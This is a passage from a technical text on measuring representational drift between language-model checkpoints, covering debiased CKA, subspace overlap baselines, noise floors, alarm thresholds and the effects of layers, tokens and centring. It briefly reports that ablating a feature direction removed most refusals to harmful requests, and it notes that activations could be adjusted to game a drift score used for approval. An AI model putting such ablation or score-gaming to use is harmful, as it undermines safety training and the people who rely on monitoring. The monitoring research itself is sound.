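With too few samples, some directions are impossible to recover. Kang and colleagues describe a variance threshold below which an estimated direction contains almost no information about the true one. They study recordings of too few neurons, but the same mathematics applies to too few inputs. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the threshold for d neurons and n prompts is 1 + √(d/n). For 4,096 neurons and 256 prompts this is 5, so a direction with four times the variance of the noise could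 not be recovered. With 4,096 prompts the threshold drops to 2, and the squared cosine between the estimated and true versions of that direction would be about 0.67.

### The overlap expected by chance

The average overlap of two unrelated subspaces, k/d, follows from a short calculation. Take any direction of length 1 in one of them. Its squared components along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so if its orientation is random, each component averages 1/d. The other subspace spans k such axes and therefore captures k/d of the squared length. In symbols, with P = VVᵀ as before,

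E[overlap] = (1/k) E[tr(P₁P₂)] = (1/k) × (k/d) × tr(P₁) = k/d

because a random P₂ averages to k/d times the identity matrix, and tr(P₁) = k. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, prove this result and confirm it by simulation. They prefer overlap to other subspace measures partly because its chance level is so simple. Measures that depend heavily on individual angles give nearly the same value for almost all random pairs in large spaces.

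For k = 50 and d = 4,096, chance overlap is 0.012, compared with the earlier figure of 0.35 for k = 9 and d = 26. A raw overlap of 0.40 would mean quite different things in these two cases, as rescaling shows:

corrected overlap = (overlap − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

The corrected value is 0.39 in the large space and 0.08 in the small one. Within a single layer of thousands of neurons, changing the rank k barely affects the chance level, but it also changes which directions are compared, and no formula can correct for that.

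The smallest principal angle needs its own baseline. An approximation in *Spectral Discovery of Jointly Smooth Features for Multimodal Data* (2020) puts the closest directions from two random 50-dimensional subspaces about 77 degrees apart in a 4,096-dimensional space, but only about 19 degrees apart for nine-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space. Someone who reported only the smallest angle might conclude that two unrelated subspaces shared a direction.

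Subspaces can also easily overlap more than expected by chance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional persona subspaces found separately in medicine, code, finance and sports, in a space of 5,120 dimensions. They overlap by 0.513 on average, about 657 times the chance level. But subspaces for writing style overlap by 0.801, and those for topic by 0.455. Comparing the persona overlap with these values is much more informative than comparing it with chance.

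The choice of rank measure can matter as much as the choice of k. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured how many directions a fine-tuning update to a weight matrix uses, and compared the results with random matrices of the same shape. The table gives the results for SFT of a small Qwen model, as a share of the maximum possible rank.

| Rank measure | Fine-tuning update | Random matrix |
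|---|---|---|
| Singular values at least 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the squared size | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Stable rank (total squared size divided by that of the largest direction) | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The update looks almost like noise by the measure in the first row, but not at all like noise by the measure in the last. The results differ because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, which the measures weight differently. These are changes in model weights, but activation spectra can also have long tails. When they do, a rule that keeps 90% of the variance may include many directions that are mostly noise.

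### Why CKA can be too high or too low

CKA needs no choice of rank, but with few inputs and many neurons it approaches 1 even for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed this with random matrices and brain recordings in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. When they shuffled the recordings to break the match with the images people had seen, ordinary CKA between the recordings and an image network barely fell.

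For two independent sets of random activations with d neurons and n inputs, an approximation they cite reduces to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, a realistic combination for language models. They got a CKA of 0.976, the value the formula predicts.

The cause is the diagonal of the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which holds each input's dot product with itself. In a large space these entries are much bigger than the rest, so the two tables look alike whatever the inputs are. The debiased estimator sets both diagonals to zero, giving K and L, and computes

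H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

Here 1 is a column of ones, so 1ᵀK1 is the sum of all the entries of K. The last two terms inside the brackets do the centring. Debiasing reduced Tang and colleagues' score from 0.976 to 0.001. The debiased score can be slightly negative, and with few inputs it still varies from sample to sample.

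Real activations bias ordinary CKA less than random ones do because most of their variance lies in relatively few directions. The effective number of dimensions, γ = (∑λᵢ)² / ∑λᵢ², therefore predicts the bias better than d. If γ is about the same at both checkpoints, ordinary CKA shrinks the measured drift, 1 − CKA, by a factor of roughly n/(n + γ). With 200 inputs, a true drift of 0.20 would appear as 0.16 if γ = 50 and as 0.10 if γ = 200. Raju used debiased CKA, which was sensible with only 50 prompts in each set.

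Recording too few neurons has the opposite effect. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that even after correction for the number of inputs, CKA is too low by a factor of about

1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two systems. With 100 neurons from each and γ = 50 in both, two perfectly aligned representations would score about 0.67. Chun and colleagues' estimator also removes the terms in which a neuron is paired with itself, and it recovered the true value in simulations with few neurons.

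This mainly affects neuroscientists, who can record only a fraction of the brain's neurons. Someone comparing checkpoints can usually record the whole layer. If they record only a sample, using the same neurons both times ensures that an unchanged model scores 1.

Two models can have a high debiased CKA without being closely related. Tang and colleagues compared seven separately trained language models on 200 questions, and every pair had a debiased CKA between 0.61 and 0.80. In another test, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.674 with its instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with an unrelated Qwen 2.5 model. A CKA of 0.67 between two checkpoints therefore indicates a large drift, even though it is far above zero.

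### Calibration by shuffling

A formula for the bias exists for only some scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use a method that works for any score that depends on matching inputs. They shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, which destroys the match, and recompute the score K times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

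They also find a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

If τ is 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.95 becomes 0.75.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the claim that image and language models come to represent the world in similar ways as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Much of the original trend in CKA came from larger models having wider layers, and more layers in which to find a good match.

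Shuffling is less useful for checkpoints of one model, because they are related and will nearly always pass the test. It is harder to tell whether a CKA of 0.97 is further below 1 than the choice of prompts would explain. Shuffling also doesn't change the overlap between neuron subspaces. Interpreting that overlap requires the k/d baseline for the low end of the scale and repeated measurements of an unchanged model for the high end.

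### Measuring the noise floor

A team can measure the floor with the data it already has.

1. Choose the layer, the preprocessing and the rank before looking at any drift figures.
2. Split the probe set at random into halves A and B, keeping paraphrases and prompts from the same template together.
3. Run both halves through the starting checkpoint and compute the distance between their subspaces. Do the same at the later checkpoint, since training may have flattened the spectrum. The average of the two distances is the floor.
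4. Compare half A at the starting checkpoint with half B at the later one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for about 100 random splits, and divide the average distance from step 4 by the average floor.
6. Train the model again with another random seed and repeat the measurements.

Steps 3 and 4 both compare different prompts in equal numbers, so their distances contain similar amounts of sampling noise. If the distance in step 4 is clearly larger than the distance in step 3, the model has probably changed. Wilam's two versions of the prompts served the same purpose.

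Suppose 1 − overlap is 0.10 between halves and 0.25 between checkpoints in one layer, and 0.02 and 0.08 in another. The first layer drifted more in absolute terms, but its drift is 2.5 times the floor (the value between halves), compared with 4 times for the second. A report should also include the raw figures, because dividing by a floor close to zero can make a trivial change look large.

This test is conservative. Running the same prompts through both checkpoints can detect smaller changes, because much of the sampling error is common to both and cancels out. Resampling the prompts and measuring how much the distance varies shows how reliable this comparison is.

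CKA cannot compare half A with half B, so one can instead compute debiased CKA between the checkpoints on each half separately and check how far the two scores differ. Shuffling how examples are paired across the checkpoints gives the score to expect if the checkpoints had nothing in common.

Repeating a run with a second seed, as in step 6, shows how much drift varies between runs with the same purpose. In Altaf's Qwen experiments, the stable rank of the update differed by 0.004 between SFT and training on Wikipedia, while repeating SFT with another seed and data sample changed it by 0.001. Training on text with scrambled word order changed it by 0.054, clearly more than the variation between runs. DPO on real preferences and DPO with half the preference labels swapped at random differed by 0.002. Repeating ordinary DPO changed the stable rank by 0.001, so the 0.002 difference is too small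 to attribute confidently to the labels.

Altaf also found two mistakes that running more seeds would not reveal. In an early set of runs, the weights were stored at low precision, and 77% to 98% of them never changed because the updates were too small to register. Much of the apparent structure in those updates was rounding. In the other case, a released checkpoint of OLMo 2 was unrelated to the main version of its supposed base model, with a cosine of 0.00 between their weights. Yet the stable rank of the difference was 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the real update. Before measuring drift, it is worth checking that the weights have changed and that one checkpoint descends from the other.

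### Setting an alarm threshold

Monitoring 32 layers at 12 checkpoints of a training run takes 384 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, we should expect about 19 false alarms even if the model hasn't changed. With a single layer, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 independent tests is still 46%.

The standard remedy is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, and Holm's method is a slightly less strict version. Both limit the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms, so it is better suited to mapping which layers changed than to deciding whether to stop training. Strict thresholds require many shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. A Bonferroni correction for 384 tests requires a p-value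 of about 0.00013, which needs at least 7,679 shuffles.

These corrections can be too strict because neighbouring layers and checkpoints tend to drift together. Gröger and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating the figure they report. If that figure is the highest score over all layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and record the highest score each time. In their simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score gave inflated results.

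The same idea gives an alarm with a stated false-alarm rate:

1. Collect N harmless training runs of the kind to be monitored.
2. For each run, record the highest drift, in multiples of the floor, over all monitored layers and checkpoints.
3. Sort these N values from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of α, set the threshold at the value in position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up.

A 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 harmless runs. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest drift measured among them, and a new harmless run of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. A 1% rate requires at least 99 runs. The rate applies to a whole training run, so at 5%, a team that does 100 harmless runs a year should expect up to about five false alarms.

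Comparing split halves of the probe set takes much less compute than 19 training runs, but it can't replace them. It shows how large a distance can arise when the model has not changed. Harmless fine-tuning does change the model and would often exceed that distance, so a threshold based on split halves would often flag harmless runs. A threshold based on harmless runs detects unusual change, which is closer to what a team wants to know, though an unusual run may still be an improvement.

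The stated false-alarm rate holds only if new runs resemble the reference runs in length, learning rate and type of data. Nghiem and colleagues' long harmless runs, for example, repeatedly set off an alarm calibrated on short runs. The false alarms from Procrustes in Raju's experiment suggest that each measure also needs its own threshold.

An alarm with a low false-alarm rate can still miss real changes. Wilam tested for this by adding artificial change points to the data, at which a set of neurons stopped changing. The detection rule found about 99% of the abrupt change points and made no false detections in 338 unaltered series, but it missed every gradual one centred on the later part of training. A team monitoring subspaces could rotate a few directions in its saved activations by known angles and record the smallest rotation that sets off the alarm.

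## How layer, data and normalisation change the result

Two teams can get very different drift figures for the same pair of checkpoints if they record different layers, use different prompts or tokens, or centre and scale the activations differently. This can happen even when both teams use enough prompts, choose a sensible rank and measure the noise floor.

### Layer

Each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running total, and researchers usually record that total. A change in an early layer carries through to later layers, where other changes add to it, so drift tends to grow with depth even if training altered every layer equally. Measuring how much a single layer changed requires feeding the same input to both versions of that layer.

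*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* measured drift at three depths in Gemma 3 1B, a language model with 26 layers, after fine-tuning it separately on four tasks. For each token, it computed the cosine of the angle between the activations before and after fine-tuning. It also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The table gives the average cosines at an early and a late layer.

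| Training task | Raw activations, layer 7 | Raw activations, layer 22 | Sparse features, layer 7 | Sparse features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

(For MultiNLI, the paper's introduction gives 0.900 and 0.509 for the sparse features.) Both readings show more drift at layer 22, but the change there appears small in the raw activations and large in the sparse features.

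The change was also spread over more directions at the later layer. For MultiNLI, a single direction accounted for 79% of the variance in the change at layer 7 but only 33% at layer 22. For mathematics, the figures were 68% and 17%. A subspace with few directions would therefore describe the change much better at layer 7 than at layer 22.

The paper also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly affects early layers, based on a count of 30 altered features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. This evidence is weak because the method lists ten features for every direction of change it flags as unusual, so the counts represent three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Safety training also changed layer 22 more than layer 7 by both cosines in the table.

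### Raw activations or sparse features

The raw cosines can be high because activations for different inputs have a lot in common. Suppose each activation consists of a part that all inputs share, with length 5, and a perpendicular part of its own, with length 1. If fine-tuning replaces every input's own part with something unrelated, the cosine between the old and new activations is

25 / (25 + 1) = 0.96

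This value is for MultiNLI at layer 22. The study did not subtract the average activation, so its raw cosines can't rule out a large change in what distinguishes one input from another.

Sparse features can exaggerate change because each one is set to 0 below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and a feature's value falls from 1.05 to 0.95, the autoencoder outputs 1.05 before and 0 after. A random change as large as the one from fine-tuning would also switch some features on or off. The study doesn't report how many, so it is unclear how far below 1 the sparse cosine must fall to indicate more than random change.

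*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an autoencoder trained on a base model still works on its chat version, using six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from web text to conversations raised the share of variance the autoencoders failed to explain by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The base-model autoencoders therefore still described the chat models' activations fairly well.

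The team then looked at tokens for which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers, so divergence did not increase steadily with depth. On these tokens, the number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, they would share between 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active rather than creating new ones.

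At least some of these changes affect behaviour. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, separately for the chat and base versions of Gemma 2 2B. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from about 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's features reduced it to about 70%. The two models received the requests in different formats, which may account for part of this gap.

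Sparse features are therefore the better guide to whether something changed and where to look. The thresholds make their cosine an unreliable measure of how much changed, and the raw cosine is also unreliable, at least without centring. Showing that a change matters requires an intervention like the one on refusal.

### Which layer to monitor

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small language models on harmless instructions in nine languages. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original at every tenth of the network's depth, using the activation at the last token of each of 88 prompts. The profiles differed between models, but cosine similarity was generally at or near its lowest point 80% of the way through the network.

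They chose this layer to study safety. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and measured how far fine-tuning had moved this difference. In five of the six models, fine-tuning in English moved it furthest, yet the English versions often stayed closest to the original rate of complying with harmful requests. In the two Llama models, compliance increased most in the versions where the difference moved least. In the larger Gemma and Qwen models, versions with small movements refused more often.

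In the layer that drifted most, the amount of drift therefore did not indicate how much safety had changed. Hawkins and colleagues measured distance only within the plane of the two main directions, which held 65% to 78% of the variance. Movement outside that plane, or drift in another layer, might have been more informative.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on corrupted versions of the same data. Later layers also changed more in most of these cases, with the exception of the small Qwen2 model trained to translate. Late layers are a reasonable place to start, but reporting only the layer with the most drift overstates the change in the rest of the network.

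### Prompts

In Raju's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, the ratio between the two drift measures varied with the type of prompt. Drift measured by Shesha, the rank correlation of distances, was 2.37 times drift measured by CKA on factual statements, 2.28 on scene descriptions, 1.82 on casual conversation and 1.44 on requests for explanations.

Raju suggests that instruction tuning makes specific adjustments for instructions but reorganises a model's representations of other inputs more broadly. These ratios show only how far the two measures diverged, not which kind of prompt drifted most. Under random noise, Shesha scores were 1.5 to 1.7 times as high as CKA scores, so the difference in scale would produce about the ratio found for requests. The ratio for factual statements is well above that range. A team that tested only requests would have had no reason to think CKA was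 missing anything.

The choice of prompts can also change a single measure a great deal. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* trained one version of Qwen2 to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative using correct labels, and another using data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. In the final layer, CKA between the two versions was 0.612 on reviews they labelled the same way and 0.260 on reviews they labelled differently. Llama 2 showed the reverse pattern on question answering, so a low CKA doesn't always identify the inputs on which the answers changed.

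In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically whether similarity on one set of inputs predicts similarity on another. They computed CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 image models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the scores between every pair of datasets. The correlation averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so the ranking of model pairs mostly carried over from one dataset to another, but the scores themselves often did not.

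How well the ranking of model pairs by similarity carried over from one dataset to another depended on the datasets and on how the models were trained. Datasets of varied everyday images gave similar rankings, while rankings from medical scans and aircraft images matched poorly with those from almost all other datasets. Scores between models trained without labels were the most consistent across datasets. Scores varied more for pairs with middling similarity than for pairs with very high or very low similarity.

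These models were trained separately, and checkpoints from one run may behave more consistently. Still, the results are a reason not to reuse a drift threshold with a different probe set. They also support using narrow probe sets to monitor a particular ability. Models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy on datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, but this relationship was weak on ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object.

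### Tokens and pooling

Averaging the activations over all the tokens in a prompt gives one row per prompt, but the result can depend heavily on the first token. Many language models produce an enormous activation there, whatever the prompt is about. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that when the averages included this token, those for almost any two words, even words chosen at random, had a cosine of about 1.000. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore left the first token out.

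*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these massive activations to a single layer, mainly using Qwen3 4B. From there through the middle layers, their direction and size stay nearly constant and hardly depend on the input. A layer profile based on averaged activations could therefore jump at that layer even if the prompts' content had not changed.

Suppose the first token's activation has length 1,000 in a fixed direction, and each of the 19 other tokens has an activation of length 10 in an unrelated direction. The 19 add up to a length of about 44. The cosine between the averages of two unrelated prompts is then

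1,000² / (1,000² + 44²) = 0.998

If every prompt has 20 tokens, centring removes the first token's contribution, because it is the same in every average. If some prompts have 10 tokens, the first token contributes 100 to their averages and 50 to the averages of the 20-token prompts. This difference is far larger than anything the other tokens contribute, so the main direction of the activation subspace would mostly reflect prompt length.

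Giving each token its own row doesn't help. One row in 20 would be a first token, lying about 1,000 units from the rest, and the direction separating first tokens from the others would account for 99.8% of the variance. A rule that keeps 90% of the variance would keep only that direction.

Using only the last token avoids the first token but makes the result depend on how the prompt ends. In a chat model, the last token is often part of the template that marks the start of the answer. If a base model and its chat version receive different templates, the comparison is between different tokens as well as different models. Running both on identical text avoids this, though one may then receive a format that was rare in its training data.

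### Centring

A large average activation can hide a tilt even when no single token is responsible. For example, the toy layer could have a fourth neuron with an activation of 100 for every prompt. If the subspace then tilts as before, so that tone moves from the second neuron to the third, the activations for the polite code prompt change from (7, 6, 5, 100) to (7, 5, 6, 100).

| Measure | Without centring | With centring |
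|---|---|---|
| Cosine between old and new activations | 0.9999 | 0.8 |
| Overlap at k = 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Overlap at k = 3 | 0.67 | Not defined, as only two directions vary |

Without centring, the first direction points almost exactly along the average activation, and topic comes second. At k = 2, tone is left out, so its tilt does not affect the overlap. At k = 3, tone is included, but the fixed average is still one of the three directions and raises the score.

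The opposite error can occur when fine-tuning shifts only the average. An uncentred subspace then turns towards the new average, although the directions that separate the prompts have not changed.

Centring each checkpoint on its own average avoids both errors but discards the shift between the two averages. That shift can be informative. Minder and colleagues used it to work out what models had learned from narrow fine-tuning. It is best to centre each checkpoint separately for the subspace comparison and also report the distance between the two averages.

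### Coordinates with very large variance

Centring removes a coordinate that is large but constant, but doesn't help with one that varies widely between inputs. Suppose a layer has 1,000 ordinary neurons with variance 1 and one outlier with variance 2,500, all uncorrelated, and the probe set is large enough to make sampling error negligible. The table shows CKA after each of two possible changes, with and without dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation.

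| Change | CKA on original activations | CKA after standardising |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 ordinary neurons take up new, unrelated patterns | 0.9998 | 0.001 |
| Only the outlier takes up a new, unrelated pattern | 0.0002 | 0.999 |

On the original activations, CKA effectively measures one neuron. The first direction of the subspace is always that neuron's axis, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found coordinates like this in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In two of XLNet's late layers, one of the 768 coordinates contributed more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random words, mainly because that coordinate's average value was so large. In BERT's layer 11, deleting one coordinate changed the similarities between words so much that the new ones explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

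Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that the ones that dominated cosine similarity did not have a correspondingly large effect on the words the models predicted. Standardising each coordinate brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning.

Large coordinates are sometimes important, though. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) found them in many of CLIP's image encoders and showed that they contribute to directions that matter for classifying images. They also found that fine-tuning the encoders on ImageNet shrank or removed these outliers. A raw distance between the original and fine-tuned encoders could therefore mostly reflect the loss of a few large coordinates, and standardising each encoder separately would hide that loss.

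Outliers can make trained models look less alike than untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2 0.5B with a very different model, FLAN-T5. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained models and 0.81 to 0.82 for versions with random weights. A score based on nearest neighbours was higher for the trained models, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the random ones.

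Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to outliers in the trained models, an explanation that fits the low scores. If one coordinate dominates each model, CKA is roughly the squared correlation between those two coordinates. For unrelated coordinates, this averages about 0.02 over 48 inputs, the most that the study's 24 word pairs could provide. The high scores for random weights may instead come from small-sample bias. With 48 inputs and about 800 neurons, the formula for this bias gives a CKA of 0.94 for unrelated random activations.

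Standardising gives a neuron that carries only noise as much weight as one that carries a strong signal. In the example with 1,001 neurons, it also makes every variance equal, so there is no longer a leading subspace to compare. Reporting results both with and without the largest coordinates is often more informative than reporting either alone.

### Whose mean and standard deviation

Standardising each checkpoint with its own statistics hides changes in how much a neuron's activation varies. Suppose fine-tuning makes the toy layer three times as sensitive to tone. Topic still moves the first neuron by 2 in either direction from its average, but tone now moves the second neuron by 3 instead of 1.

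| Standard deviations used | CKA between the checkpoints |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Each checkpoint's own | 1 |
| The base model's for both | 0.78 |

With its own statistics, each checkpoint ends up with a spread of 1 on both neurons, and the change disappears. Using the base model's mean and standard deviation for both keeps it:

z = (x − mean in base model) / (standard deviation in base model)

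Tone then has a spread of 1 before fine-tuning and 3 after it. If a neuron barely varied in the base model, this method divides by a tiny number and turns a small new response into a huge one. The toy layer's third neuron didn't vary at all, so the formula divides by zero. Setting a minimum standard deviation solves this, but the minimum is another setting to report.

With either method, CKA cannot detect a change that multiplies every activation by the same factor. *POUR* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method, describes this as an advantage because CKA then ignores overall changes in size caused by randomness in training.

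Someone monitoring a model may want to know about changes in activation scale. In a classifier with no later normalisation, doubling the last layer's activations leaves the top answer the same but makes the model more confident in it. The ratio of the two centred matrices' norms, ‖Y‖ / ‖X‖, detects this and takes almost no extra computation.

Scaling each prompt's activation to length 1, as Raju did, discards still more information. It hides a change in the size of the response to a single prompt, as well as a change in size across all prompts.

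### Changing CKA without changing the answers

Davari and colleagues (2022) showed that CKA can change substantially even when a network's behaviour barely changes. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Davari's team modified the representations in several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, while leaving the network's function almost unaffected.

A change in one prompt's activation can lower CKA sharply. Suppose ten neurons in a layer vary independently with variance 1, and the probe set has 1,000 prompts. If one prompt's activation moves 100 units along a previously silent neuron, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.30, although the other 999 activations haven't changed. If that neuron has no effect on later layers, every answer stays the same. The overlap at k = 10 falls only to 0.9, because the new direction replaces just one of the original ten.

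A low CKA can therefore come from one unusual prompt. Deleting the most influential prompt and recomputing the score is a quick check for this. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. It compared a variant of CKA with a direct test of function, in which part of one network has to work with part of another, and found that the two could differ significantly. Someone could also adjust the activations to get a good score, which matters if the drift measure might influence whether a model gets approved.

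### Cosine beside CKA

Comparing two measures that miss different kinds of change can narrow down which kind occurred. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* uses CKA with the centred cosine, which compares the two models' activations for each input. In the toy layer, the two measures give these results.

| Change | Average centred cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace tilts | 0.8 | 1 |
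| Inputs rearrange | 0 | 0.47 |
| All activations double | 1 | 1 |

If the cosine is low and CKA is near 1, the layer has probably rotated. If both are low, the relations among the inputs have changed as well.

In the noise study, the two measures showed similar patterns, so rotation alone can't explain the differences between models trained on clean and corrupted data. Wrong labels generally caused the largest changes and reduced performance the most. Clean models trained with different random seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890 with one another, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 between clean and noisy models.

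The seed mattered much more when many labels were wrong. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama 2's accuracy at judging reviews was 95.7%, 83.5% or 27.2%, depending on the seed. A CKA score from one noisy run may therefore be a poor guide to other runs with the same amount of noise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* correctly treats a low CKA as definitive evidence that the relations among inputs have changed, but the example with one displaced prompt shows that the change need not be widespread.

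### Settings to report

The table lists the choices, besides sample size and rank, that can change a drift measurement, and what a reader needs to know about each.

| Choice | Effect on the result | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Later layers usually show more drift, partly because earlier changes carry forward | Drift at every recorded layer, and the rule for choosing any single layer |
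| Raw activations or sparse features | Raw cosines can stay near 1 while many features switch on or off | Both readings, the autoencoder, and the effect of a random change of equal size |
| Prompts | Scores and thresholds may not carry over to other inputs | The source of the prompts, and drift for each type separately |
| Tokens and pooling | The first token can make unrelated prompts look identical or turn prompt length into the main direction | Which tokens, how they were combined, and the exact template |
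| Centring | A large average can hide a tilt, while centring discards any shift in the average | Whose average, and how far it moved |
| Large coordinates | One coordinate can determine both CKA and the first direction | The largest coordinate's share of the variance, and results without it |
| Scaling | Each checkpoint's own statistics hide changes in spread | Whose standard deviations, any minimum, and the ratio of overall sizes |
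| Unusual prompts | One prompt can lower CKA sharply | The score without the most influential prompt |

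## Telling a change in the model from a change in the data

Suppose a team fine-tunes a general chat model on medical questions. The team then compares the subspace of the base model's activations on ordinary web prompts with the subspace of the fine-tuned model's activations on medical questions, and finds an angle of 40 degrees between them. Fine-tuning may have rotated the subspace. But the base model's activations on medical questions may also occupy different directions from its activations on web prompts, in which case some or all of the angle was there before fine-tuning. The measurement can't separate these two causes because the team changed both the model and the inputs.

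When two activation matrices come from different checkpoints and different inputs, no single angle between their subspaces can show whether the difference comes from the model or the data. This makes the comparison a bigger problem than choosing an unsuitable probe set. The mistake is easy to make when monitoring a deployed model, since users' prompts change while the developer keeps updating the weights.

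### The four-cell design

The remedy is to run both models on both sets of inputs, which gives four activation matrices.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A | B |
| Fine-tuned model | C | D |

Each comparison along a row or column changes only one thing:

- A with C shows how the model changed, measured on old data.
- B with D shows how the model changed, measured on new data.
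- A with B shows how the data differ, as the base model represents them.
- C with D shows how the data differ, as the fine-tuned model represents them.

The team in the example compared A with D. The next table gives four invented cases. Each subspace is a single direction, and all the directions lie in one plane, which keeps the arithmetic exact.

| Invented case | A–C | B–D | A–B | C–D | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
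| Only the data differ | 0° | 0° | 40° | 40° | 40° |
| Fine-tuning turns both subspaces equally | 40° | 40° | 0° | 0° | 40° |
| Fine-tuning affects only the new data | 0° | 30° | 10° | 40° | 40° |
| The two changes cancel | 40° | 40° | 40° | 40° | 0° |

The team's angle is 40 degrees in three of these cases, although fine-tuning changed nothing in one of the three. In the third case, a probe set of old prompts would show no drift, even though the model's handling of medical questions had changed considerably. In the last case, the fine-tuned model represents medical questions in the directions the base model used for web prompts, so comparing A with D suggests that nothing changed.

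Measuring the data shift in the base model and subtracting it doesn't work either, because angles between real subspaces rarely add up so neatly. For geodesic distance or the largest principal angle, the triangle inequality gives only a range:

|d(A, D) − d(A, B)| ≤ d(B, D) ≤ d(A, D) + d(A, B)

If A and D are 50 degrees apart and A and B are 30 degrees apart, fine-tuning could have turned the new-data subspace by anything from 20 to 80 degrees. If the team has kept the base model and the old prompts, it can resolve this ambiguity with two more passes, running the base model on the new prompts and the fine-tuned model on the old ones.

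Of the two model comparisons, A with C is the natural choice for studying forgetting, since Wu found that forgetting followed drift on inputs from the earlier tasks. B with D shows more about what the model learned. The two data comparisons use different prompts, so they also need the split-half noise floor.

### Comparing different datasets in one model

Comparing A with B requires a measure that works when the inputs differ. Principal angles between neuron subspaces work because they compare directions among neurons rather than individual inputs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses this property in image models, comparing the principal components of the same internal units across 14 datasets of different sizes with a score inspired by principal angles.

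CKA needs paired inputs because its numerator multiplies each row of one matrix by the corresponding row of the other. The pairing is arbitrary when the datasets are unrelated, and CKA can't be computed if the datasets differ in size.

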